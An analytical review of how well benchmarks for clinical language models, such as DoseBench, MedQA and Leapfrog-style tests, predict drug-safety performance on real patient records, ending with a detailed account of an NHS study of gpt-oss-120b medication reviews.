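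*MedicalBench* (2026) describes a patient whose notes listed calcium acetate with every meal, an antiviral only three times a week and a high dose of furosemide, which removes excess fluid. To a specialist, this combination suggests kidney failure. GPT-5 answered that kidney failure was unrelated to the notes because they did not mention it. A model that made this mistake while checking a new prescription would miss a reason to lower the dose. However, this is a single case chosen to illustrate a weakness.

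*Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model must infer a patient's condition and then recognize that it rules out a drug the patient is taking. No diagnosis code records the condition, but laboratory results or a report reveal it. For each such drug, the test includes another drug the same patient received that the condition does not rule out, so a model can't succeed by calling every drug dangerous.

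The benchmark's weak point is its answer key. In the example, the answer scored as correct is that kidney disease rules out the antibiotic vancomycin for an 83-year-old woman in intensive care. But doctors regularly give vancomycin to such patients, adjusting the dose and monitoring the drug's level in the blood. A model that reasoned like a good pharmacist could correctly infer the kidney disease and still be marked wrong.

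### Finding a fact in a long record

*RxEval* (2026) tests how well models choose medicines for patients with long histories, and includes the most direct experiment on risks buried in a patient's record. In 137 cases, two Gemini models had selected a drug that the patient's allergy list ruled out. The researchers repeated the list at the end of the prompt and reran the questions. In 117 cases (85%), the model no longer chose any drug on the list.

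The models could evidently interpret an allergy entry, so most of the errors came from overlooking it. They would probably have corrected some of these errors on a second try at the unchanged questions, so 85% probably overstates the effect of repeating the allergy information. The experiment also didn't measure how the reminder affects correct answers, and such a reminder could lead a model to reject suitable drugs.

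It is less clear whether the length of a record itself causes errors. In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), which uses the records of obstetric and gynaecological patients, accuracy fell steadily as records grew longer, and the models' explanations drew on less of the relevant evidence. But patients with long records may also have more complicated illnesses. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), strong models lost much less accuracy on long records. Llama 3.1 70B answered 96.4% of questions correctly for the shortest quarter of the records and 93.8% for the longest, which ran to nearly 27,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

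*Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) found that the length of a patient's history had no effect on how well models listed the patient's current medicines. They did as well with 25 years of history as with ten. The task became harder as the number of medicines increased. Mistral-7B found 96% of the medicines for patients taking one and 24% for patients taking eleven, while Llama 3.3 70B remained almost perfect up to 16.

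These results are compatible if performance depends on whether the question points to the relevant fact. The Finnish questions and the request for a medicine list both specified what to look for. In *RxEval*, the question was about treatment, so the model had to consider allergies without being prompted. If this explanation is right, a hospital could make many implicit risks explicit by having the model list the patient's allergies, current medicines and kidney results before reviewing the prescription. This would not help with facts missing from the record.

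### Noticing that a fact is missing

DoseBench, the set of painkiller questions by Kousar and colleagues, includes 42 questions whose correct answer is AMBIGUOUS, either because a necessary fact is missing or because the question calls for clinical judgement. Mistral-7B answered only 7.1% of these correctly, while GPT-5.6 Terra answered 78.6% correctly. GPT-5.6 Terra's score is partly due to a general tendency to avoid definite answers. It also failed to give one about 37% of the time when the label plainly forbids the dose.

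Kousar and colleagues then tried two kinds of help, one of which was a checklist covering the dose, the timing and any missing information. With the checklist, all eight models recognised more of the ambiguous questions, with a median gain of 25 percentage points. GPT-5.4 mini's recognition rate rose from 69.0% to 95.2%, but it also called so many answerable questions ambiguous that its overall accuracy halved, from 62.2% to 30.9%.

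The other kind of help, a sheet of facts from the drug labels, raised every model's overall accuracy but made six of the eight worse at recognising ambiguous questions. GPT-5.4 mini recognised 69.0% of them without the sheet and 33.3% with it. A model may be more likely to apply a rule it has been given, even when the person has not supplied the facts the rule requires. Developers who connect a model to a drug reference should therefore test it on incomplete questions, because a better score on complete ones could hide this loss.

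In the absent version of the warfarin case, the model must both recognise that a fact is missing and ask for it. DoseBench does not test whether the model asks, but a small experiment described in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) does. A simulated patient complained of vomiting and revealed other facts only when the model asked. The patient had diabetes and had been skipping insulin, which can be fatal during such an illness. The diabetes came up in one of three ordinary conversations, and in none of the three where the model had extra instructions meant to improve the consultation.

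The patient then mentioned the skipped insulin unprompted, and every model recognised the danger and gave more urgent advice. An explicit test would have measured this knowledge, but most of the models had not asked the question that would have let them use it. Six conversations are too few to estimate how often this happens. It also depends on the complaint, because in six conversations about calf pain the models always learned of a recent long car journey, a classic warning sign for a blood clot. They may ask better questions when a symptom has a well-known cause than when the danger lies in the patient's medicines. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) records several failures to ask about medicine-related dangers, including a model that suggested antidepressants without asking about drug allergies.

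### A test with matched pairs

Models probably miss more implicit risks than explicit ones, but none of this evidence measures the difference for drug risks. Measuring it would require testing models on the same case in both forms, changing only how openly the text states the danger. No published study appears to have done this.

Two studies come close to isolating the effect of making a drug risk implicit. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gave models each request from a doctor in two forms, one complete and one that relied on the earlier conversation, for example by saying "it" instead of naming a test. Patient data and correct answers stayed the same. The incomplete wording lowered scores by 2.2 to 5.3 percentage points on average, depending on what the doctor left out. However, it obscured what the doctor wanted, while the danger stayed as visible as before. MedPIC-Bench,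 by Hou and colleagues, also uses pairs, but they differ in a fact about the patient, which changes the correct answer.

A direct test would take, say, 100 dangerous prescriptions and write each as an explicit and an implicit case. The model would see the two separately. Here is an invented result:

| | Implicit version right | Implicit version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit version right | 70 | 22 | 92 |
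| Explicit version wrong | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The model's accuracy is 92% on the explicit cases and 74% on the implicit ones. It caught 92 risks when the text stated them, and it also caught 70 of those (76%) when the text only implied them. A hospital that has only an explicit benchmark score needs this last figure to estimate how many of the risks the model catches when they are stated it would also catch when they are less obvious.

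The 18-point gap comes entirely from the 26 pairs in which only one answer was right, since in the other 74 both were right or both were wrong. If hiding the fact made no difference, those 26 would divide about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4 would occur by chance about once in 1,900 tests. A hundred pairs are therefore enough to detect a gap this large but not to measure it precisely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 27 points. The four pairs in which only the implicit version was right may be due to chance, because models often change their answers when asked the same question again. Asking each question several times would show how much this variation affects the results in the table.

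A model that flagged every prescription would get all 200 of these cases right and show no gap between the explicit and implicit versions. The test therefore also needs matched safe cases in both forms. The safe counterpart to the man with the painful knee could be an otherwise healthy man who takes a statin. The explicit version would name the statin, and the implicit one would mention regular cholesterol tests after which the clinic adjusts his tablets. A model that warned him against ibuprofen in the implicit version would be reacting to the mention of tests rather than to what they imply.

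MedPIC-Bench gives reason to expect such errors. On average, its 28 models were right 57.7% of the time when a change in the patient made a safety rule apply, but only 37.1% of the time when the change made the rule stop applying. In one case, the rule called for a lower dose of tramadol, a painkiller, if kidney function was below 30, and the patient's was 52. The answer from Lingshu-32B, a medical model, included the 52 and correctly stated that no drug needed a lower dose, but the model chose tramadol anyway. Hou and colleagues found that the changed fact appeared in 85.6% of the models' wrong answers of this type. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, got both cases right in only 48.3% of pairs.

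Each kind of implicit risk would need its own set of pairs. For buried risks, researchers could put the same sentence about warfarin either beside the question or deep in the record. For absent risks, a simulated patient would mention warfarin only if the model asked about other medicines. A single average over all three kinds could hide the fact that a model infers risks well but never asks about missing information.

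Doctors or pharmacists should take the test too, with each person seeing only one version of a case. The clues in the implicit versions may be too weak for anyone to act on, for example if the text mentions only "regular blood tests". If the professionals' scores fell as much as the model's on the implicit versions, the gap would reflect the weak clues rather than a problem particular to the model.

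## Whether results on simulated cases predict results on real ones

Matched pairs could show how much worse a model performs when a risk is only implied, but the patients would still be invented. A hospital wants to know whether a model that does well on invented patients will also do well on the hospital's own patients. The best evidence that simulated results can predict real ones comes from the older, rule-based software that already checks prescriptions in hospitals.

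### The Leapfrog test of prescribing software

The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, runs a test of this software. Each hospital receives 10 to 14 invented patients, with ages, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them into the record system it uses for real patients. A licensed prescriber then places a set of test orders and records any warnings. The score is the share of unsafe orders that set off a correct warning.

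Almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024, according to Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*. Each hospital gets a slightly different version, so nobody can prepare for the exact orders. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* traces the orders to incidents in which patients suffered serious harm or died, so they are realistic in that important respect. To meet the standard in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), the software must warn about at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors.

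In 2013 Leung, Keohane and colleagues compared these scores with the number of preventable drug injuries to real patients in 1,000 adult admissions to five community hospitals between 2008 and 2010. For every 5% increase in a hospital's score, their analysis predicted 43% fewer injuries (confidence interval 12% to 63%), or about four fewer per 100 admissions. AHRQ PSNet's *Relationship between medication event rates and the Leapfrog computerized physician order entry* (2014), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, concludes that systems which pass the test "are likely to successfully prevent medication errors".

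That conclusion is too strong for a study of five hospitals. The 1,000 admissions make each hospital's injury rate more precise, but there are still only five scores to compare, and a hospital with good software may also employ more pharmacists. The estimated effect also cannot hold over a wide range, since four successive 5% increases in score would leave only 0.57⁴, or about 11%, of the injuries. Leung and colleagues found no significant relationship once they added errors that could have harmed a patient but did not, which is odd because a working warning should prevent those errors too. Still, nobody appears to have published even this kind of comparison between benchmark scores and patient harm for language models.

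The Leapfrog test also has an advantage over most benchmarks because it examines the software as the hospital has set it up. Co and colleagues measured how much this matters for Medi-Span, a commercial drug database. They ran one version of the test on the product as supplied, with every possible alert switched on, and compared the result with the 2018 scores of hospitals that used Medi-Span.

| Type of order | Medi-Span as supplied | Average hospital using it |
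|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Drug unsuitable for the diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Potentially fatal order | 100% | 81.2% |
| All orders | 94% | 65.7% |

Individual hospitals using the same database scored from 24.2% to 100%. Hospitals can raise the severity at which an alert appears or switch off whole groups of alerts, often to spare doctors too many warnings. The product as supplied has none of these restrictions, and a score that counts only detected dangers does not penalize the extra warnings. Two of the five researchers work for Medi-Span's maker, but bias in the product's favour would not easily explain the wide range among hospitals.

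Like the 94% figure, a language model's benchmark score usually comes from tests run outside any hospital. Co and colleagues expect the performance of AI systems to vary even more between hospitals than that of rule-based systems, because it will depend on local data as well as settings.

### Doctors on paper and in the clinic

Researchers have also compared how doctors handle invented cases with how they behave at work. In 1997, actors posing as patients with four common conditions made unannounced visits to clinics at two Veterans Affairs medical centres. Twenty doctors each saw eight of these cases and also answered written vignettes that matched the actors' stories. According to *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), the doctors carried out 76.2% of the recommended steps with the actors and 71.0% in the vignettes. Their score based on the medical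 records of the same visits was 65.6%, probably because doctors do not write down everything they do. UCSF (2004) announced similar results from a larger study by Peabody, one of the researchers, with scores of 73% with actors, 68% in vignettes and 63% in medical records.

Average scores on the vignettes were therefore lower than those in the clinic, but within about five points of them. Group averages could be this close even if the doctors who did best on the vignettes were not the ones who did best with the actors.

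*The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* tested individual doctors in seven Chinese provinces and found much weaker agreement. Actors posing as patients made 720 unannounced visits, and at least a week later the same doctors were meant to treat a virtual patient with the same condition on a computer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.37 for taking the patient's history, 0.27 for the physical examination and −0.03 for ordering tests. Only 146 of the virtual cases could be matched to a visit, so the doctors who completed both may not be typical. If the result holds more widely, simulated cases are better at measuring how a clinic performs on average than at picking out its best doctors, which is more like choosing a language model.

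### Why the link may not hold for language models

A rule-based checker that warns about warfarin and ibuprofen for an invented patient will do the same for every real patient whose record lists both drugs. It can fail when the record is incomplete. Co and colleagues note that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date, so warnings about drugs that harm a fetus may never appear. The same gaps can affect a language model, and because it has no fixed rule, its answer may also change with the surrounding text. It might warn about the two drugs in a three-line vignette but overlook them in a long record.

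Like licensing exams, vignettes also leave out skills that any practising doctor has but a model may lack, such as telling a current prescription from one that ended last year. A link between simulated and real performance in doctors is therefore a reason to look for one in models, but does not show that one exists.

### Exam questions matched to real notes

Alaa and colleagues looked for a link between simulated and real results using the licensing exam questions in MedQA. They classified each question's correct answer as a drug or a diagnosis and gave it a standard medical code. For each question, they searched the records of a large academic medical centre for about ten doctors' notes that mentioned the same drug or diagnosis in the section where the doctor assesses the patient and sets out a plan. They removed the plan and gave the model the rest of the note with the exam question and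 its answer options.

For each model, the paper calculates α, the probability that the model is right on a real case given that it was right on the matching exam question. If success in the exam guaranteed success on real notes, α would be 1. The last column below is not from the paper. It is calculated from the other three, assuming they all cover the same questions, and is approximate because of rounding.

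| Model | Accuracy on MedQA | Accuracy on real notes | α (exam answer right) | Accuracy on real notes if exam answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

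GPT-4 was right on 28% of all the real notes and on 29% of those that matched an exam question it had answered correctly. When α is this close to the overall accuracy on real cases, knowing a model's exam answer is almost no help in predicting whether it will handle a particular real case. Alaa and colleagues draw this conclusion for the models in general.

For several of the others, though, the comparison understates how much the exam predicts. PMY MedLlama got 75% of the exam questions right, so its α covers three quarters of the cases and can't differ much from its overall success rate of 0.36. Even if it had failed every real case whose exam question it got wrong, its α would have been only 0.36 ÷ 0.75, or 0.48. It is more informative that PMY MedLlama succeeded on about 45% of the real notes whose exam questions it got right, and 9% of those whose questions it got wrong. Biomerge, Orpomed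 and JSL MedLlama also show large differences.

These four models were therefore less likely to get the real case right if they had answered the exam version incorrectly, but even after a correct exam answer they failed the real case more often than not. Some of this association may have nothing to do with medicine. Both versions had the same question and options, so a model that picked the same option regardless of the patient's details would get both right or both wrong.

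MedQA scores did not help in choosing between models. PMY MedLlama and GPT-4 ranked first and second on the exam, but Llama 3, which ranked sixth of seven, was the most accurate on real notes. The rank correlation between exam scores and accuracy on real notes, which would be 1 if the order were identical, is about zero. Leaving out GPT-4 raises it only to about 0.1. With so few models, however, this comparison could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

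### How far to trust the MedQA experiment

The matching is the experiment's main weakness. Suppose an exam question asks which drug to start for a newly diagnosed diabetic, and the answer is metformin. The search could return a note about a man with pneumonia whose treatment plan includes continuing his usual metformin. Asked which drug to start for him, a good model would look for an antibiotic and be marked wrong, because the expected answer would still be metformin. Nobody knows how many of the pairs were like this. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that a shared drug or diagnosis may not be the best measure of similarity, and suggest that clinicians help define a better one.

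GPT-4's fall from 0.71 to 0.28 is also hard to interpret because the model often gave no answer to the real notes. Alaa and colleagues describe the non-response rate as notably high but do not report it. If GPT-4 had left half the cases unanswered, it would have been right on 56% of the rest, which is better than Llama 3's overall figure. A hospital would still want to know that a model often fails to answer, but failing to answer is a different problem from giving bad advice, and changing the prompt might fix it.

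Irrelevant material in the notes and mismatched questions are more likely causes of the fall in accuracy than the lack of answer options in real cases. Alaa and colleagues suggest the latter, but their own procedure kept the options. An earlier study by Hager and colleagues found a smaller fall. According to *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), models in that study that did well on licensing exams lost up to 15% when they had to diagnose patients from a database of real hospital records.

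The evidence is indirect for drug safety, because MedQA focuses more on diagnosis, relative to treatment, than doctors' notes do, and Alaa and colleagues do not report results for drug questions separately. The models they tested are also several generations old. Current models might perform much better on untidy notes, but their higher exam scores alone would not show that.

### What invented patients leave out

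The writer of a vignette has already decided which facts matter. Alaa and colleagues counted the medical concepts in real notes and in MedQA vignettes and found far more in the notes, many of them irrelevant to the decision. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) suggests how much this kind of selection can help. In a multiple-choice radiology test, supplying clean evidence written by clinicians raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and reduced high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%.

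Real records also contradict themselves. In a vignette, the man with the painful knee "takes warfarin". His real record might list warfarin, include a clinic letter about switching him to apixaban, and show that the pharmacy dispensed both last month. His latest kidney test could be 14 months old. When his doctor asks what he takes, he might mention "the pink one for my heart". Before a model can check for interactions, it has to work out which drugs he is taking or recognise that the record doesn't show which.

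Simulated consultations bring back some of this difficulty, but their patients, like those in GeriMedBench, usually answer what the model asks. A real patient may misunderstand the question, forget a drug or keep quiet about a herbal remedy. Raman and colleagues estimated the effect of such differences from data on how well chatbots identify medical conditions. Accuracy was 95% when doctors wrote the prompt, 83% when patients described the problem in a single message, and 64% when the information emerged over a conversation. The drop at each step could change if the steps came in a different order, and accuracy may fall less for checking a prescription than for making a diagnosis.

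Many of the questions clinicians ask chatbots also differ from exam questions. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected questions from 357 clinicians who were comparing chatbots. Only about a third resembled the factual questions in exams. Another third concerned treatment and guidelines, often for a particular patient. In about 20% of conversations, the clinician replied to the model before judging its answer. Chen and colleagues audited 56 medical benchmarks and rated 66% as insufficiently diverse or representative.

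### What model-written patients add

Language models now write many simulated patients, which gives them features that real patients do not have. *Demo* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical method for mental health questions. A program assembles a patient from lists of disorders, symptoms, medicines and personal details. A small language model then writes the patient's question and can restyle it, for instance at an eighth-grade level or with too many capital letters. This method gives researchers close control over the cases, and it produced 3.2 million prompts. The program can also prompt for a message that lacks detail, but the model then selects what to omit, whereas real patients omit details they do not know are important, which may include the one that makes a drug dangerous.

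*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tests whether results depend on which language model writes the invented records. The researchers kept the clinical facts fixed and had a second model rewrite the text. The four models tested ranked in much the same order on three of four tasks. On the fourth, a retrieval task, every model scored lower with the new text, and the rank correlation between the two versions was −0.40. Four models with similar scores can easily change places, so the reversal means little, but the drop in every model's score shows that wording alone can make retrieval harder. Language models wrote both versions, so the experiment cannot show how the tested models would do on notes written by hurried doctors.

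Models often also grade the simulated cases. Liu and colleagues had three small models judge the same answers, and the models agreed at a rate close to chance (average kappa 0.118). Two of them reached opposite conclusions about whether patients who gave few details were more likely to be told to see a doctor. Stronger graders would probably agree more often.

A model's score also depends on what counts as success. In *KlinikeBench*, the best pass rate under the strictest rule was 29.4%, while the highest diagnostic accuracy was 90.7%. Only a comparison with real consultations could show which figure better predicts how a model would perform in a clinic.

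### Model rankings in 2026

Two studies from 2026 compare the rankings of current models on different kinds of cases, and their findings differ. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on 852 standardized scenarios and on 365 cases built from real laboratory reports. The scenarios state the clinical question and supply the facts needed to answer it. In the cases built from real reports, the model must notice what is wrong, and the prompts are about seven times as long.

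The rank correlation between the simulated scenarios and the real reports was 0.19. Qwen3.8-Max came third on the scenarios and ninth on the real reports, while OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, rose from seventh to first. Baichuan-M4, a medical model, came first on the scenarios and second on the real reports.

Scenarios may still predict performance on real data despite these results. With only ten systems, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.51 to 0.73, so the true relationship could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive. The scoring also differed, because models earned points on the real reports for naming a source that supported the rule they applied, which may favour a search tool. Zhao, Yang and colleagues also used OpenEvidence through its website but ran the other systems under fixed conditions.

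Rankings were more consistent in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which 149 doctors compared answers from four systems without knowing which system had written them. The questions included 620 that doctors had put to OpenEvidence and 187 from OpenAI's HealthBench. OpenEvidence came first on both sets, and the order of the three general-purpose models was broadly stable. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was smaller on HealthBench, where its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14 percentage points, compared with 25 on the doctors' questions.

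OpenEvidence had an interest in this result. It supplied the real questions, recruited the doctors and ran the survey, although outside researchers agreed the plan and analysed the data. Only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted completed the evaluation. The study also provides little evidence about HealthBench's own scores, because doctors compared the answers directly and did not use the benchmark's automated grading. When Feng and colleagues had language models repeat the doctors' comparisons, the models mostly agreed on the winner but ranked the other systems differently.

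The two studies may be compatible. Feng and colleagues changed the source of the questions, but each question was still short and stated what the doctor wanted to know. With the laboratory reports, the models had to find the problem first. Benchmark rankings may therefore carry over to real questions of a similar form but become unreliable when the real task requires an extra skill. If so, a drug-safety test that states the risks explicitly would be a reasonable guide to how models answer doctors' direct questions, but a poor guide to how they review whole records.

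Neither study isolates drug safety. Testing whether models' drug-safety benchmark scores predict how well they review real records, like the NHS records that Normand and colleagues used, would require more models than researchers have tested so far. If ten models showed a correlation of 0.6 between benchmark scores and performance on real records, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 30 models, it would run from about 0.31 to 0.79. Even that interval would be somewhat too narrow, because models from the same company tend to share training data and methods and so provide less evidence than independent models would.

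## A test on real patient records in the English NHS

Nobody has yet run a comparison of that size, but Normand and colleagues examined in detail how one model performs on real records. They asked an expert clinician to judge its medication reviews of 277 patients.

The records came from a database of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The median patient had 666 entries, covering diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays. The entries were coded and did not include doctors' notes, although a few prescriptions seem to have kept short written instructions. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download it, so the researchers could run it inside the secure computer system that held the records.

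For each patient, the model read the whole record in date order, with no drug reference to consult. It listed any problems, proposed an intervention and stated whether anyone needed to act. The clinician then marked each listed problem as right or wrong, noted problems the model had missed and judged the intervention.

A purely random sample would have contained few serious prescribing errors, so the researchers selected three groups of 100 patients. Patients in the first group matched at least one prescribing safety indicator, a rule for finding a known error in records, such as prescribing an anti-inflammatory painkiller to someone with a peptic ulcer. The second group matched no indicator but resembled the first in age, sex, number of drugs and contact with their GP (family doctor). The third group also matched no indicator and consisted of 50 patients the model had flagged and 50 it had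 not. The researchers later excluded 23 of the 300 patients because of poor data.

### Three levels of success

The clinician found that 206 of the 277 patients had a problem that called for action, and 71 had none.

| What the model had to do | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a patient who had a problem | 206 of 206 | 100% |
| Identify all of that patient's problems correctly | 121 of 206 | 58.7% |
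| Then propose a fully correct intervention | 71 of 121 | 58.7% |
| Clear a patient who had no problem | 59 of 71 | 83.1% |
| Get everything right | 130 of 277 | 46.9% |

These same answers would have had 100% sensitivity, 83.1% specificity and 95.7% accuracy on a benchmark limited to whether each patient had a problem. Most drug-pair tests and many prescription tests use this kind of yes-or-no question.

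The 46.9% combines two very different results. The model got everything right for 83.1% of the patients without a problem, but for only 34.5% (71 of 206) of those with one. Three quarters of the sample had a problem, so the same model would have scored higher on a group in which fewer patients had one.

Many of the other answers were partly right. The model failed to identify the problems fully and correctly in 85 patients, but it found at least one real problem in each. For 28 of them, every problem it listed was real, but it missed at least one other. For the other 57, it mixed real problems with false ones, and in the median case 60% of the listed problems were real. Where it had identified every problem correctly, 46 of its interventions were partly right and four were wrong. A pharmacist might find such answers useful, but would have to check every item to know which to discard.

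Normand and colleagues also used the third group to estimate how the model would perform in the general population. They estimated a specificity of 92.3% and a positive predictive value of 90.2%, again with no missed patients. By these estimates, 41.5% of adults have a medication problem that calls for action, which is surprisingly high for a population that includes healthy young people. The eight indicators in the final analysis together match only about 0.14% of people at any one time. A large difference is expected because the indicators cover only a few kinds of error, but the clinician may also have accepted minor problems because the model had suggested them.

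### What went wrong

The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting despite uncertainty | 51 | Telling a woman to stop the contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, without checking whether she was still pregnant |
| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Starting calcium and vitamin D for a 90-year-old woman with dementia in palliative care |
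| Misunderstanding how the NHS works | 30 | Urging insulin for a woman with type 1 diabetes who must already have been getting it from a hospital |
| Factual error | 25 | Describing Monomil XL, a brand of angina drug, as an opioid |
| Choosing an unsafe way to reach the right goal | 23 | Stopping the antidepressant amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it over several weeks |

Only 25 failures (14%) were factual. Normand and colleagues attribute the other 153 to context, meaning that the model knew the relevant pharmacology but applied it badly to the patient. One patient, for example, was taking methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, for a rheumatic disease, together with the painkiller naproxen. The model correctly recognised that the two drugs interact, which would have earned it full marks on a drug-pair test, but it recommended withholding the methotrexate. Withholding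 it could have brought back a serious disease, and the clinician wanted the patient's specialist consulted first.

Another patient, a 56-year-old woman, had prescriptions for ramipril, a blood pressure drug, in tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. The model took the second prescription for a mistake and advised stopping it. But her doctor wanted her to take 3.75 mg a day, and no single tablet contains that amount.

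One of the frailest patients was an 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and coronary heart disease. She had come off aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all four. The clinician thought stopping them was appropriate for someone near the end of life. That is reasonable, but the clinician saw the same coded record as the model and had to infer why the drugs had been stopped. The patient's own doctor might have known of another reason.

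The ratio of about six contextual failures to each factual one depends on how the researchers classified the failures. They counted nine failures to notice specific dangers, such as a missing folic acid prescription for someone on methotrexate, as overconfidence, though a gap in knowledge could also explain them. Not knowing which tablet strengths exist, or that a drug needs tapering, is arguably a factual failure too. Counting those nine, all 30 misunderstandings of the NHS and the four tapering errors as factual would give 110 contextual failures and 68 factual ones, a ratio of about 1.6 to one.

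The model said Monomil XL contained clopidogrel for one patient, was a calcium channel blocker for another and was an opioid for a third. Adding a lookup in an official drug list would have corrected these errors, but it would not have shown whether a frail woman's doctor had stopped her drugs on purpose.

### Harm, complexity and repeated runs

An experienced clinician rated the harm that would probably have resulted if someone had followed the model's faulty advice without checking it. The clinician expected no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5% and moderate harm (extra treatment or lasting injury) in 7.5%. One case was potentially severe and none was likely to be fatal.

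Normand and colleagues say they rated all 178 failures for harm, but their percentages fit a total of 147, the number of patients for whom the model did not get everything right. If 147 is the right total, 12 of the 277 patients (4.3%) could have suffered moderate or severe harm. The researchers caution that medication reviews mostly concern long-term treatment, where mistakes tend to do less damage than in an emergency. The low harm ratings are therefore weak evidence that a system would be safe for advising on urgent prescriptions.

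The model did worse with more complicated patients. On a scale from 0 to 1 based on the clinician's marks, its average score was 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and the number of long-term conditions, but the three factors together explained only 10% of the variation, so a short medicine list did not guarantee a good review. Part of the decline may come from the scoring, because the model can get full marks on a patient with no problems just by correctly saying there are none, but has many chances to lose marks on a patient with five.

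Running the model again on the same record often produced a noticeably different review. The researchers ran it ten times per patient and had a second language model score each answer against the clinician's findings. The gap between a patient's best and worst scores averaged 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 27 of 190 patients had highly consistent scores. The second model's scores varied much less when it graded the same answer repeatedly, so most of the variation came from the reviews themselves.

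The decision to flag a patient was more stable, but only when the first run raised a flag. Later runs then raised one again 96.4% of the time. When the first run gave an all-clear, later runs repeated it only 62.9% of the time, so a GP who asked again would have had more than a one-in-three chance of getting a warning.

### Why the records could not supply an answer key

The researchers had hoped to take the answers from existing patient records instead of relying on a clinician's judgement. When GPs and pharmacists in England carry out a structured medication review, they go through all of a patient's medicines and enter codes for the outcome. If those codes were reliable, the records would contain thousands of answers.

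The codes were almost useless for this purpose. Patients' medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of the reviews coded as finding a problem, and after 30.2% of those coded as finding none. Looking at longer or shorter periods did not help. Testing a model against later drug changes would therefore have graded it largely on noise.

The reviews do seem to affect prescribing. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *SMRs cut prescribing of potentially inappropriate medicines by up to 40%* quotes Danny Bartlett, who leads clinical work at a primary care training school, saying they "clearly drive medication changes". The more likely explanation is that the codes describe the outcomes poorly and that medicines also change for reasons unrelated to the review. For example, a patient may refuse a change, or a shortage may force one.

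Prescribing safety indicators were a better but still imperfect source of answers. Normand and colleagues began with ten from an established set of 56 and dropped two after finding errors in their own search code. Among the 73 patients who matched the remaining eight, the clinician agreed in 51 cases (69.9%) that the problem called for action. The clinician agreed in all nine cases involving anti-inflammatory painkillers in patients with peptic ulcers and all six involving two heart drugs in patients with heart failure, but in only five of ten involving patients on methotrexate with no recorded liver test. In 20 of the 22 cases where the clinician rejected the indicator, the patient had some other problem.

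This disagreement suggests that benchmarks built from published prescribing rules may contain wrong answers. If the clinician was right, a benchmark that treated every rule match as an error would have had the wrong answer for about three patients in ten. The rules agreed well with the clinician's judgment on absolute contraindications, although there were very few such cases.

The indicators also provide a stricter test of the model's sensitivity, because the problem to be found came from a rule and not from the model's own list. The model flagged all 52 patients whose indicator the clinician confirmed, but named the specific problem in only 43 (82.7%). The headline figure of 100% does not reflect the nine known errors it missed. When it did name the problem, it proposed the right intervention in 40 of 43 cases. Getting one known problem right is easier than getting a patient's whole review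 right, and a benchmark made up of such problems would mostly test the part of the work that this model did best.

### Did the reviewer follow the model?

The clinician first saw each record without the model's answer, but only to decide whether the record contained enough information for a judgement. The next screen showed the record and the model's answer side by side. The clinician never listed the patient's problems before seeing the model's list. People who see a plausible answer first tend to accept it, which is known as anchoring, and may overlook problems it leaves out.

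Normand and colleagues used the repeated runs to estimate the size of this anchoring effect. If the displayed answer had not influenced the clinician's verdicts, a fresh run should have matched them about as often as the displayed run did. The displayed run matched the clinician's verdict on whether there was a problem in 95.7% of patients, and the researchers calculated that a fresh run would match it in 87.8%. They therefore put the effect at 7.9 percentage points or more.

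It is probably larger. Their calculation assumes that a fresh run would clear 62.9% of all 71 patients with no problem, but the model had already flagged 12 of them and would most likely do so again. Allowing for this lowers the expected agreement to about 85%. A fresh run would then clear just over half of the 71 patients, compared with the reported 83.1%. Either the additional flags would be false alarms, or some of these patients had problems that the clinician missed because the first run had not mentioned them.

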